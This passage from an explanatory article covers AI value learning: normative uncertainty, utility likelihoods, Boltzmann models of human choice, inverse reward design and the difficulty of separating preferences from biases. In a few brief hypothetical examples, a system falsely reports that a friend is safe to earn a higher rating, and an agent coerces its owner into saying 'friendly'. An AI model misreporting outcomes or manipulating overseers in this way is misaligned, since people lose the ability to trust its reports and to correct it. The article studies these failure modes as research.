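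Ecoffet and Lehman's second scheme, variance voting, divides each theory's action values by a standard deviation based on the situations the agent encounters. An agent using it took account of the number of people at risk and chose the compromise when the theories' probabilities were close. But the scheme failed when they added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. The agent never took that action, but adding it often changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing.

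A one-step calculation shows why. Suppose X is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10, and the theories are equally probable. Without the doomsday action, the agent diverts the trolley when X exceeds about 6. Adding the doomsday action greatly increases the utilitarian standard deviation, which shrinks the difference between hitting one person and hitting X. The threshold rises to about 32, so the agent never diverts the trolley.

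These were toy environments with one training run per variant, and the agents didn't revise the theories' probabilities from experience. The trade-off also applies beyond these experiments. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no deterministic voting rule based on rankings can always respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant alternatives, unless one voter decides everything. A weighted sum with fixed units satisfies both conditions, but the designers have to know the units.

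Choosing a theory at random, in proportion to its probability, is also risky. If a theory with a probability of 0.1% favors shutting down the internet forever, and the agent draws a theory at every step, it has about a 63% chance of shutting down the internet within 1,000 steps.

### Uncertainty about value itself

In "Normative Uncertainty without Theories" (2020), the philosopher Jennifer Carr argues for choosing the option with the highest expected value, despite worries about comparing theories. Her agent is uncertain directly about how valuable things are, much as it might be uncertain about their weight, and doesn't first divide its uncertainty among whole theories. It might wonder, for example, whether a fish's suffering is as bad as a person's. Aboodi (2022) responds to Carr in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*.

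The average then makes sense because the numbers are part of what the agent is uncertain about. *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* makes the same assumption explicit by treating value as absolute rather than comparative. "Act b is worth 1" and "act b is worth 10" become different hypotheses, each with its own probability, so multiplying U2 by 10 is no longer just a change of notation. But the designers still have to justify those probabilities. Evidence about which options a person prefers can't, alone, favor one hypothesis over the other unless the likelihood links the size of a utility to something observable.

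### Candidates with enormous stakes

In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney proposes the more limited solution of comparing only theories that share principles strong enough to support a comparison. Even a natural comparison of this kind can produce alarming results. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. Both theories value a life equally, which provides a common unit. In expectation, a lie is as bad as losing 10^−6 × 10^100 = 10^94 lives, so the person should not lie even to save the eight billion people now alive.

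Armstrong's example is "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average utility by 2 to the power of the population. For 10,000 people with an average utility of 1, the result is about 10^3010. Even if an agent gave this theory a probability of one in 10^3000, the theory would add about 10^10 to the expected value of creating those people. Their value under ordinary total utilitarianism is only 10,000.

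Evidence may not solve this problem. Ninety-four independent observations, each ten times as likely under utilitarianism, would cancel the factor of 10^94 in the lying case. But suppose the likelihood includes a one-in-a-billion chance that someone is feeding the agent exactly these observations whatever the correct goal is. Then the observations can shift the odds by a factor of at most a billion, however many there are.

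With infinitely many candidates, the average may not exist. If candidate n has probability 2^(−n) and assigns an action a utility of 4^n, it contributes 2^n to the average, and the sum grows without limit. A prior that favors simple candidates doesn't prevent this by itself, because a short formula can describe an enormous number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to expected utility theory.

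The obvious remedy is to keep every candidate between 0 and 1. A candidate with probability p then contributes at most p to the difference in expected utility between two actions, so one with a probability of one in a million matters only when the others are almost evenly balanced. But compressing an unbounded function into that interval changes how it ranks gambles. Suppose the designers replace the number of lives saved, n, with n/(n + 1,000). Saving 1,000 people for certain scores 0.5, while an even chance of saving a million or nobody scores slightly less. The agent therefore chooses the certain 1,000, although the gamble saves 500,000 on average. This is the wrong choice if the designers want to save as many people as possible on average.

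Bounds also don't guarantee that improbable candidates have little influence. In Sophie's case, both theories are bounded, and the absolutist one prevails because almost every real decision uses only a small part of the utilitarian range. To avoid this, the designers need to compare how much ordinary decisions matter under each candidate, which they can't do from the preferences alone.

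## What counts as evidence about a utility function

A hypothesis about the world predicts observations. If it rained overnight, the street is probably wet in the morning, so a dry street is evidence against rain. The hypothesis that a particular utility function is correct predicts nothing by itself. Suppose a utility function U assigns 1 to a clean kitchen and 0 to a dirty one. The hypothesis that U is correct doesn't by itself change how likely a robot is to find the kitchen clean or its owner cheerful.

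Someone has to specify the utility likelihood, P(observation | U), which is how probable each observation would be if U were correct. The shopper in the banana example could work out her likelihood from what she knew about her friend's tastes and her own, but a newly built agent has only the likelihood its designers give it.

### Labelled outcomes

Designers can give the agent descriptions of outcomes, each with a rating. Under the simplest likelihood, a rating is highly probable given a candidate if it is close to the utility that candidate assigns to the outcome. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) compares this to image recognition, where programmers train a system on labelled examples because nobody can write down a rule for spotting cats in a video. The rewards in Everitt and Hutter's design are also labels, and each one rules out every candidate that assigns the current state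 a utility different from the reward.

The method works if the ratings are accurate and the examples distinguish the intended utility function from the other candidates. Soares retells a machine-learning parable about a program trained to find tanks hidden in woods. It did very well on the photographs its makers had held back for testing, but badly on new ones. Its makers had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy day, so the program had learned to detect brightness.

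Training examples may fail to distinguish between candidate utility functions. Suppose one candidate values happy people, while another values anything human-shaped that says it is happy. If the examples are all real people, happy or suffering, both candidates predict the same ratings, so the examples don't change their relative probabilities. A smiling puppet with a low rating would favor the first candidate, but the designers might not think to include one. Soares would like the agent to notice such gaps and ask about them. But it might ask about many irrelevant details, such as wind patterns and elevation, before it asks whether brains matter, and the programmers may have lost interest by then.

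An operator can also end up rating the system's report of what happened, when the designers wanted a rating of what actually happened. In another of Soares's examples, an operator needs to hide a friend who is in danger. The system can take the friend to safety, or abandon the friend and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. If the system reports in both cases that the friend is safe, and the operator trusts it, abandoning the friend gets the higher rating.

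### Choices and the speed of learning

People also reveal what they want by choosing. The usual likelihood for choices is Boltzmann-rational:

P(c | U) = exp(β × U(c)) / (sum of exp(β × U(c′)) over all the options c′)

Under the Boltzmann distribution, a person is more likely to choose better options, and β sets how reliably they do so. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows the chance of a mistake shrinks toward zero. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula for a person who on average gets within some fixed distance of the best result. Of the distributions over choices that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution makes the fewest additional assumptions.

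Suppose an agent thinks its owner is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. Under the tea candidate, tea is worth 1 and coffee 0, and under the coffee candidate the values are reversed. The owner picks tea. With β = 1, the probability of this choice is e/(e + 1), or 0.73, under the tea candidate and 0.27 under the coffee candidate. The priors are equal, so the posterior for tea is also 0.73. Each further choice of tea multiplies the odds by e, so the posterior is 0.95 after three choices in total.

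With β = 5, each choice multiplies the odds by e⁵, about 148, so seeing the owner choose tea once raises the posterior that she prefers it to 0.99. The agent is nearly certain from the same observation because its designers assumed that she rarely makes mistakes. If her real β is 1 and she prefers tea, she will pick coffee 27% of the time, so an agent that assumes β = 5 has a 27% chance of being 99% sure of the wrong candidate after one observation.

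Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured how much this matters. They simulated people giving feedback to a robot in small grid worlds, and compared a robot that assumed β = 1 with one that first estimated β from 20 pieces of feedback on tasks whose rewards it already knew. When the simulated people made many mistakes, the robot that estimated β learned much better than the one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as a robot that knew the true β.

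Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If the owner prefers tea but absent-mindedly takes coffee, that choice has a probability of 0.27 under the correct candidate at β = 1, but only 0.007 at β = 5. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the low side. But a low β slows learning. At β = 0.1, the agent needs to see the owner choose tea 30 times in a row to become 95% sure of the preference, and it may have to act long before that.

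Choices alone can't reveal β, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. This is why the robot needed tasks with known rewards. Fixing β puts utilities on a common scale, since under a Boltzmann likelihood larger utility differences then produce more consistent choices. But the designers then have to assume that a more consistent person cares more, when she may only be more careful.

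*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) covers how developers train language models on people's judgments, and notes that the usual model sets β to 1. A variant assumes that people choose at random 10% of the time, which limits how much one choice can show. With β = 5, one choice of tea moves the posterior to 0.94 instead of 0.99, and with two options no choice can multiply the odds by more than 19. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes using a different β for each judgment, so that less reliable judgments count for less.

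All these versions treat mistakes as random. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that a Boltzmann likelihood can badly mislead the agent if people err in a consistent direction. However, Ghosal and colleagues found that estimating β still helped with several simulated biases.

### Instructions, interruptions and other implicit choices

Jeon and colleagues argue that designers can treat much of human behavior as a choice from a set of options, even though most of it doesn't look like one. The designers need to specify the options the person had and a grounding, which translates each option into something the robot could do. The Boltzmann formula then gives the likelihood. Jeon and colleagues call any behavior that fits this pattern a reward-rational choice.

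| What the agent observes | The person's options | What the agent takes the person to have compared |
|---|---|---|
| She switches the robot off | Switch it off or do nothing | Stopping here and carrying on |
| She says "Avoid the rug" | The instructions she could have given | The routes that fit each instruction |
| She praises or scolds the robot | Praise or scold | What the robot did and what she expected |
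| A carpet has no footprints | The states the room could have been in | The past behavior that would produce each state |

The meaning of an instruction depends partly on what the person could have said instead. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. A robot that considers these alternatives can therefore infer that it should go somewhere and stay dry. It still needs to know which routes fit which instructions, which Jeon and colleagues identify as a main difficulty in learning from language.

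The agent usually can't observe which options the owner had, so it has to assume them. Suppose the coffee machine was broken on the morning she picked tea. Tea was her only option, so her choice had probability 1 under both candidate utility functions, and the posterior should have stayed at one half. An agent that didn't know about the machine would have moved it to 0.73. Similarly, if she switches off the vacuum robot because she is going to bed, a robot that considers only the two options in the table will conclude that it was vacuuming badly.

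Agents can combine different kinds of behavior by multiplying their likelihoods, provided that the observations are independent given the utility function. But if the owner made one pot of tea and drank three cups from it, she made something closer to one choice than three, and an agent that counts three will be too confident.

### A hand-written reward as a clue

Designers can also write down a reward function and have the agent treat it as evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function for those terrains and never thinks of lava. A robot that takes her function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

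In their likelihood, Alice is more likely to write a reward function if it produces good behavior in the environment she had in mind:

P(written reward | U) ∝ exp(β × the average utility, according to U, of the behavior that the written reward produces in the training environment)

Suppose three equally likely candidates agree about dirt, grass and targets, but value crossing lava at −10, 0 and +10. No behavior in the training environment involves lava, so the written reward is equally probable under all three, and they remain equally likely. The robot has learned what Alice wants on dirt and grass but is still uncertain about lava.

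A value learner would still drive through the lava in this example, because the lava's value averages to zero across the candidates and the route through it is shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sampled candidates from the posterior and chose the route with the highest worst-case value across the sample. Unlike averaging, this rule depends on where each candidate's zero point is set. They got the best results when they set the value of typical training behavior to zero under every candidate.

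"Inverse Reward Design" tested robots on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. Robots that treated the written reward as a clue to the intended one reliably avoided the lava when they had a separate indicator for each terrain. When they had to work from 50 raw sensor readings, they still drove into it less often than robots that took the written reward literally. All the methods did worse when a program first classified each patch as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes mistook lava for a target.

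To compute the likelihood, the designers must specify which environment Alice had in mind and assume that her mistakes are random. The pool of candidate utility functions must also include one close to her real goal. For example, if the sensors reported terrain only as color values, a simple weighted sum of colors probably couldn't express "avoid lava". A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold.

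### A description that the correct utility must satisfy

So far the designers have written a separate rule for each kind of evidence. With a criterion of correctness, like those Bostrom discusses in *Superintelligence*, they need only one rule. He gives the example of an agent whose goal is to realize whatever values are described in a sealed envelope.

Together with the agent's ordinary beliefs about the world, such a value criterion determines the likelihood of every observation:

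P(observation | U) = Σ_w P(observation | w) × P(U | w) × P(w) / P(U)

Suppose the note in the envelope is equally likely to recommend tea or coffee, and the agent knows from experience that people who recommend tea are nine times as likely to collect teapots as people who recommend coffee. If it learns that the note's author collected teapots, its probability that the note recommends tea rises to 90%. The designers only had to define what the agent was trying to find out, without mentioning teapots.

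For a real agent, the criterion has to pick out human values. One of Yudkowsky's proposals, as *Superintelligence 21* summarizes it, is to point the agent at whatever people are talking about when they use a particular word for what they want. Because the best criteria may be very difficult to implement, Bostrom (2014) offers a fallback, the "Hail Mary" approach, in which the agent adopts the values of an AI elsewhere in the universe. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that no satisfactory definition of human values exists and that the standard concept of preference is inadequate. He suggests defining values as mental representations that encode what the brain has learned to treat as valuable.

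A small difference in the criterion can determine whether an agent has reason to manipulate its evidence. *Superintelligence 21* imagines an owner who keeps calling certain actions "friendly". Unlike a reward maximizer, a value learner would treat the word as a clue to some property it cares about, so tricking the owner into saying it would only make the clue less informative. One commenter objects that the owner's words make an action a positive example, so forcing her to say "friendly" is a valid way to generalize from the examples. Another replies that this depends on whether the agent takes the word to be a cause or a consequence of the property. Both are right, but about different criteria. Coercion satisfies the criterion "whatever the owner calls friendly" but not "the property that normally leads the owner to say friendly".

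### Does this only relocate the problem?

Writing a likelihood or a criterion may be no easier than writing a utility function. The blog post *What is ambitious value learning?* considers learning a complete utility function from human behavior, with unlimited data and computing power. A commenter points out that attempts to write down what we want tend to fail once a machine optimizes them hard, and expects attempts to write down how to learn it to fail too. Someone still has to specify what a human is, how to handle a person's inconsistencies, and how to read goals from behavior or a brain. According to the commenter, none of these is an objective fact the agent could discover.

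Even a goal that everyone can define may lose its meaning as the agent learns. In Soares's example, programmers want a system to make diamond. Their model of physics represents the world as atoms, so they label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write code that finds the atoms in the system's model. Later the system adopts a better theory, in which the world consists of protons, neutrons and electrons, and the code finds no atoms in the new model.

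Suppose the system gives the new theory a probability of 99.9999%. Under that theory it counts no diamond in any outcome, so every action is worth zero. Its choices therefore depend only on the remaining 0.0001% probability that carbon atoms are fundamental. It will sacrifice any amount of real diamond to do slightly better in a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. More evidence for the correct physics won't help, because the system's choices will still depend only on the old theory as long as that theory has any probability.

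*Ontology identification* is the problem of connecting a goal to the right things in a changing model of the world. Soares suggests that an agent might return to its original examples whenever its model improves and work out again what the labels referred to, but he thinks making this precise requires new ideas. Every likelihood in this section faces the same difficulty. In the tea example, the agent needs code that finds the owner and recognizes a choice in whatever terms the agent comes to use. In a comment on *a sketch of a value learning sovereign*, its author mostly agrees that a correct model of human mistakes would also cover those caused by people and machines describing the world differently, but considers the problem worth studying separately.

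The best reply to the relocation argument is that a description can be much shorter than the thing it describes. "The numbers in this year's Oslo telephone directory" picks out hundreds of thousands of digits in a few words, because the directory already contains them. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, applies this distinction to values. Specifying what people want may take a great deal of information, but that information is in human brains, and the program that extracts it could be fairly simple. He sees no strong reason why this program must be complicated when the goal is a limited task, such as making one strawberry with few side effects. But he writes that nobody has proposed a satisfactory version, even in principle.

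The lava experiment is modest evidence that moving the problem can help. Alice had to tell her robot only where her reward function was meant to apply, which is much easier than listing every hazard it might meet. But this worked in a toy world whose designers had already supplied a suitable pool of candidates. Relying on a short description is also risky, since one wrong word in the request for a directory can make every number wrong. Moving the problem somewhere smaller and more tractable is worthwhile, but designers still have to solve it.

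### When the likelihood is itself learned

An agent could be uncertain about both the likelihood and the utility function, and learn both. Soares calls one version of this "doubly indirect", in which a hand-coded system would learn from labelled examples how to model its operators and act on their intentions. But the system needs a further rule to determine how the examples count for or against each method. This rule is a likelihood for the candidate likelihoods, and the designers have to supply it or have the agent learn it using yet another rule.

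Mathematically, the regress always ends in an assumption. Write L for a rule that links choices to utilities. Averaging over the possible rules gives

P(observation | U) = Σ_L P(observation | U, L) × P(L | U)

which is another utility likelihood, fixed in advance by the prior over rules. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that people tend to pick the drink they like, and gives 10% to the odd rule that they tend to pick the one they dislike, with β = 1 in both cases. After one cup of tea, its probability for the tea candidate is 0.68 instead of 0.73. However many cups follow, the probability never exceeds 0.9. The figure of 90% came from the designers, and no amount of tea drinking can test it.

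An agent can learn to tell people's mistakes from their preferences by watching them pursue goals it already knows, as the robot did in the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues. For example, an agent that knows which drink somebody else likes could ask its owner to pick that drink, and see whether she picks the right one. The agent then doesn't have to assume in advance what mistakes people make. It needs only the weaker assumption that they make the same kinds of mistakes on assigned goals as on their own.

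Yudkowsky also worries that if the learned rule has no short form that people can understand, good behavior during development gives them little reason to trust it afterwards. A rule such as "something good just happened if the humans smiled" could work well on a small scale and fail disastrously when a powerful agent acts on it.

### Whether there is a correct function to find

All these methods assume that some candidate utility function is correct. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that human values don't have the form of a utility function. Spizzirri also argues that data about what people choose can't establish what anyone ought to choose, and that assuming people have a utility function only moves this gap into the model. The paper draws on the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A utility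 function has to rank every pair of outcomes, including those where such values conflict.

A woman can't decide between becoming a nurse and becoming a violinist, and an extra $100 a year for nursing wouldn't settle it. She does prefer nursing with the extra $100 to nursing without it. No utility function that treats her indecision as equality can represent all these attitudes, because it would have to give the violinist's life the same value as both versions of nursing and also value one version above the other. An agent with a pool of utility functions will fit the nearest one and misdescribe at least one of her attitudes.

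Designers could keep several scores and discard only the options that are worse than another option on every score. As Spizzirri points out, the agent still has to pick one of the remaining options, which requires a weighting, an arbitrary choice, or a human decision.

Spizzirri concludes from Berlin's view that the utility assumption is false, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a contested philosophical position. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, the post's author suggests a way around the objection: rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and find a utility function that makes it optimal. Such a function exists if the ranking does, even when the person's own choices are contradictory. Another participant replies that "best" is as obscure as "true" was, and that anyone ranking the sequences would face hard judgment calls with no standard to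 check them against.

If "correct" means only that a utility function satisfies the designers' criterion, a posterior of 95% has a clear meaning, but the designers have chosen what it is a probability of. Their criterion may also fail to pick out a single function. A participant in the same discussion notes that people with different life experiences end up with different values, so observing someone in many simulated lives might not reveal one consistent set. The participant suggests first learning how people want their lives to go, then learning their values only from lives like that. The post's author replies that this assumes people are reliable about how they want their lives to go, even if they are mistaken about everything else, and the participant admits to being almost certainly mistaken about how they want their own life to go.

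## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses a lot of sleep over it and misses the deadline anyway. Most people would recognize the planning fallacy, our tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, but an agent that took this behavior at face value might conclude that the student likes losing sleep and being late. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show that an agent that treats every mistake as random can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

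### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two components. The reward function R is what the person wants. The planner p turns a reward function into behavior, and it includes all the person's skills, biases and errors. The result is a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every possible situation:

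p(R) = π

An agent can observe π, but it needs R. Its utility likelihood is an average over the possible planners:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) × P(p)

If planners are deterministic, the first factor is 1 when p(R) = π and 0 otherwise. The second factor, P(p), is the probability of each planner before the agent sees any behavior. Without it, the likelihood is undefined and the agent can't update. A Boltzmann likelihood avoids this problem by giving one planner a probability of 1.

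The Boltzmann formula can be read as a model of mistakes or of fully rational choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare methods from economics and machine learning for inferring preferences from sequences of choices. Economists derive the formula by assuming that people always choose what is best for them, given passing reasons that the observer can't see. Suppose a woman picks tea on 73% of mornings and coffee on the rest. If the coffee mornings are mistakes, a helpful robot should always bring her tea. If she has a private reason for wanting coffee on those mornings, the robot should bring her coffee then. Both readings give her choices the same probabilities, so a record of her choices can't show which is right.

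### Any reward function fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent knows the environment and the person's entire policy, so it has nothing more to learn by watching. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives, which proves the theorem.

For example, a nurse who works hard to keep her patients alive might want them all dead, if her planner (the process that turns her wants into actions) produces excellent nursing whatever she wants. Nothing she does can rule out this absurd explanation. Observing a perfectly rational person in more environments can reduce the ambiguity about what they want, but more observation doesn't help here, because the nurse's policy π already specifies what she does in every situation.

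An agent that doesn't know which reward function is correct might look for a policy that is reasonably safe under all of them. A policy's regret under a reward function is how far its value falls short of the best policy's value under that function. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem that Everitt and four colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with unreliable reward signals. For any policy, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward function.

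Suppose a robot has to go left or right. One reward function gives 1 for left and −1 for right, and another gives the reverse. If the robot goes left, its regret is 0 under the first function and 2 under the second. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 under both, and no other policy has a lower maximum expected regret. The general result holds because every reward function in the pool has an opposite, so a policy that does well under one does badly under the other.

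This is a worst case over all reward functions. A value learner maximizes an average, so it can do much better if it starts with a good prior over planners and rewards. But it can't get that prior from the person's behavior.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, though it often solves similar ones. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, for example, but most of them are very complicated, so a preference for simplicity counts against them. An agent could similarly weight planner–reward pairs by the length of the shortest program that produces them, as AIXI weights environments, but three absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit.

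| Planner | Reward function | The person this describes |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces π whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and acts by reflex |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing exactly what π does, 0 otherwise | Wants to do exactly what they do, and never errs |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing exactly what π does, 0 otherwise | Hates everything they do, and always errs |

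An agent that accepted the indifferent planner and the zero reward would have no reason to prefer one action over another. If it accepted the greedy pair and acted in the person's place, it would copy all the person's mistakes. If it accepted the anti-greedy pair, it would do anything except what the person would do.

Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns the shortest program for any fitting pair into a program for π, so π can't be much more complex than the simplest fitting pair. Building any of the three absurd pairs from π takes only a few more instructions, so each is nearly as simple as the simplest fitting pair. If that pair takes a million bits and the added instructions take 100 bits in total, each absurd pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits.

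The correct pair (p, R) also has an opposite, (−p, −R), that produces the same behavior. The planner −p responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative, so applying −p to −R gives p(R), which is π. Someone who pursues their goals skillfully therefore behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goals and is equally skilled at defeating them. The second description adds only two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the first. If the agent gave both pairs the same weight, R and −R would cancel out in its average.

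Pairs of similar complexity can have very different probabilities, since each additional bit halves a pair's weight. If the minus signs add ten bits, the correct pair is 1,024 times as probable as its opposite. But the number of added bits depends on the programming language, and in some languages the opposite pair is shorter.

Switching between any two languages changes measured complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large. A contrived language could encode the correct pair as the single symbol "0". Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their results to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations their results rely on add at most a small number of bits. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, although what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question. Designers could pick a language that favors the correct pair, but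 they would first need to be able to recognize that pair.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalizing slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring only the reward function to be simple still allows a reward of zero, which is as simple as possible, and requiring only the planner to be simple still allows the greedy planner, which is very simple. Even if designers require the planner and the reward function to be equally complex, an absurd pair can meet this condition by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

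### Is the correct pair more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the amount people would pay for goods changed after they thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When psychologists asked which choices in the Allais paradox were rational, people gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the correct pair contains a lot of information that isn't in the policy.

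A critic of the paper found a gap in this argument. The correct pair may be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the policy. If people's behavior results from what they want and how they pursue it, the shortest program for that behavior may have to represent both. Any program for the indifferent planner would then contain the correct pair plus a few extra instructions, so it would be slightly longer. The proofs about the three absurd pairs do not rule this out.

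The critic also pointed out that a similar argument would count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics. A theory could put the entire history of the universe into its initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Physicists don't worry much about such theories, but the split between laws and initial conditions matters less to them, because theories that agree about every possible experiment are equally useful for prediction. Two planner–reward pairs that agree about all behavior can still lead an agent to do opposite things.

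The conjecture therefore remains unproved. Simplicity might favor the correct pair over the opposite one, but only by a few bits, which is a small margin to rely on. The brain also may not divide cleanly into a planner and a reward function. If the simplest account of behavior has a dozen interacting parts, someone still has to decide which parts the agent should serve and which it should improve on.

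### Better predictions don't help

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar point without using complexity theory. In his "easy goal inference problem," the agent has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open, even for simple decisions in a toy universe.

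Machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to imitate that person. Suppose a program predicts every move an amateur chess player will make, including the blunders. To play better on her behalf, it has to distinguish her goal of winning from mistakes such as losing her queen. The model of her mistakes determines which parts of her behavior the program should keep or discard. Christiano doubts that such a model is any easier to write than a complete model of human behavior.

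Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving. Rawat and Rust describe how developers at Google Maps inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Most drivers are fairly good at getting where they want to go. Christiano doesn't expect the same approach to work for designing a city or running a company, where people's decisions are further from rational.

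### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs normative assumptions, which it can't derive from observation. These concern which reward functions are likely, or what counts as roughly rational behavior. Examples are that people usually do what is good for their goals, and that a choice someone later regrets was probably a mistake. People already share many such assumptions, which is why they often agree about what somebody else wants.

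A value learner attributes preferences to people in order to satisfy them. The blog post *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we treat things as having beliefs and goals in order to predict them. So accurate predictions aren't enough to show that a value learner has attributed the right preferences.

Looking inside the person's head may not avoid the need for such assumptions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player has an excellent hand that loses only if her opponent holds one particular pair of cards. He has been betting very confidently, and she calls, meaning she matches his bet. Two opposite goals could explain her decision. She might want his money and be relying on the odds, or she might want to flatter him by letting him win and have inferred from his confidence that he holds the winning pair.

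If she were a computer program, we could check whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above one half or below it. But we would have to trust that the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her estimate. A brain has no labels, so we need further assumptions to decide what its parts represent.

### Learning goals and biases together

One approach is to list some plausible biases and infer them together with the person's goals. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. If a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its immediate value, someone will take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

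One program used a simulated person's route through a small town with donut shops and a vegetarian café as data. A naive discounter sets out for the café without foreseeing the temptation on the way, and stops for donuts. A sophisticated discounter foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. The program started with a prior over the person's utilities, beliefs, discounting and random noise, and updated all of them by Bayes' rule.

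In one test, the person ate donuts twice and went to the café once. The program put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise.

A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, and it depends on which biases Evans and colleagues chose to include. They also asked 120 people to explain similar walks. The participants favored explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it, even though they had already seen trips suggesting that the walker preferred the café. Their agreement with the program is evidence that it captured a common normative assumption, which is useful if designers want to build in that assumption.

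A bias can reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behavior would. Someone who prefers a café to a donut shop and never feels tempted walks straight to the café, which reveals little about how much they like donuts. A long detour around the donut shop suggests that they like donuts a lot. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites earlier evidence that irrationality can help an agent infer rewards if the agent models the irrationality correctly.

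Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of listing biases in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people planned routes through grid worlds, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce each person's behavior. They had to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone doesn't rule out that the person wants the opposite and plans to get as little of it as possible, so they also assumed either that the person was close to optimal or that the agent knew the rewards for some tasks.

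Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this inaccuracy hurt performance far more than learning the bias helped. They concluded that agents would need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

More recent work mostly starts with a specific theory of human limitations. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models users whose limited memory gives them false beliefs. In simulations, an assistant that already knew how the environment worked could work out a user's memory capacity just by watching the user act.

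In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) studied drivers who overlook some objects around them. They simulated 1,000 drivers in a grid world and inferred each driver's attentional biases from 125 trips. They recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but were less successful with parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers attend to parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on their behavior. In a more realistic simulator, 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate the biases of each of 215 simulated drivers.

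Banerjee and colleagues also tested inference that ignores attention. They simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice, then fitted a standard model that could explain the behavior only through random errors, impatience, or an extra reward or penalty for driving on ice. The best fit was much noisier than the simulated driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also drove over only one of two ice patches that the simulated driver crossed about equally often. Data can therefore count against a particular planner when the alternatives are limited. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the theorem allows every possible planner. But Banerjee and colleagues gave their own method the true reward function and left inferring rewards and biases together for future work.

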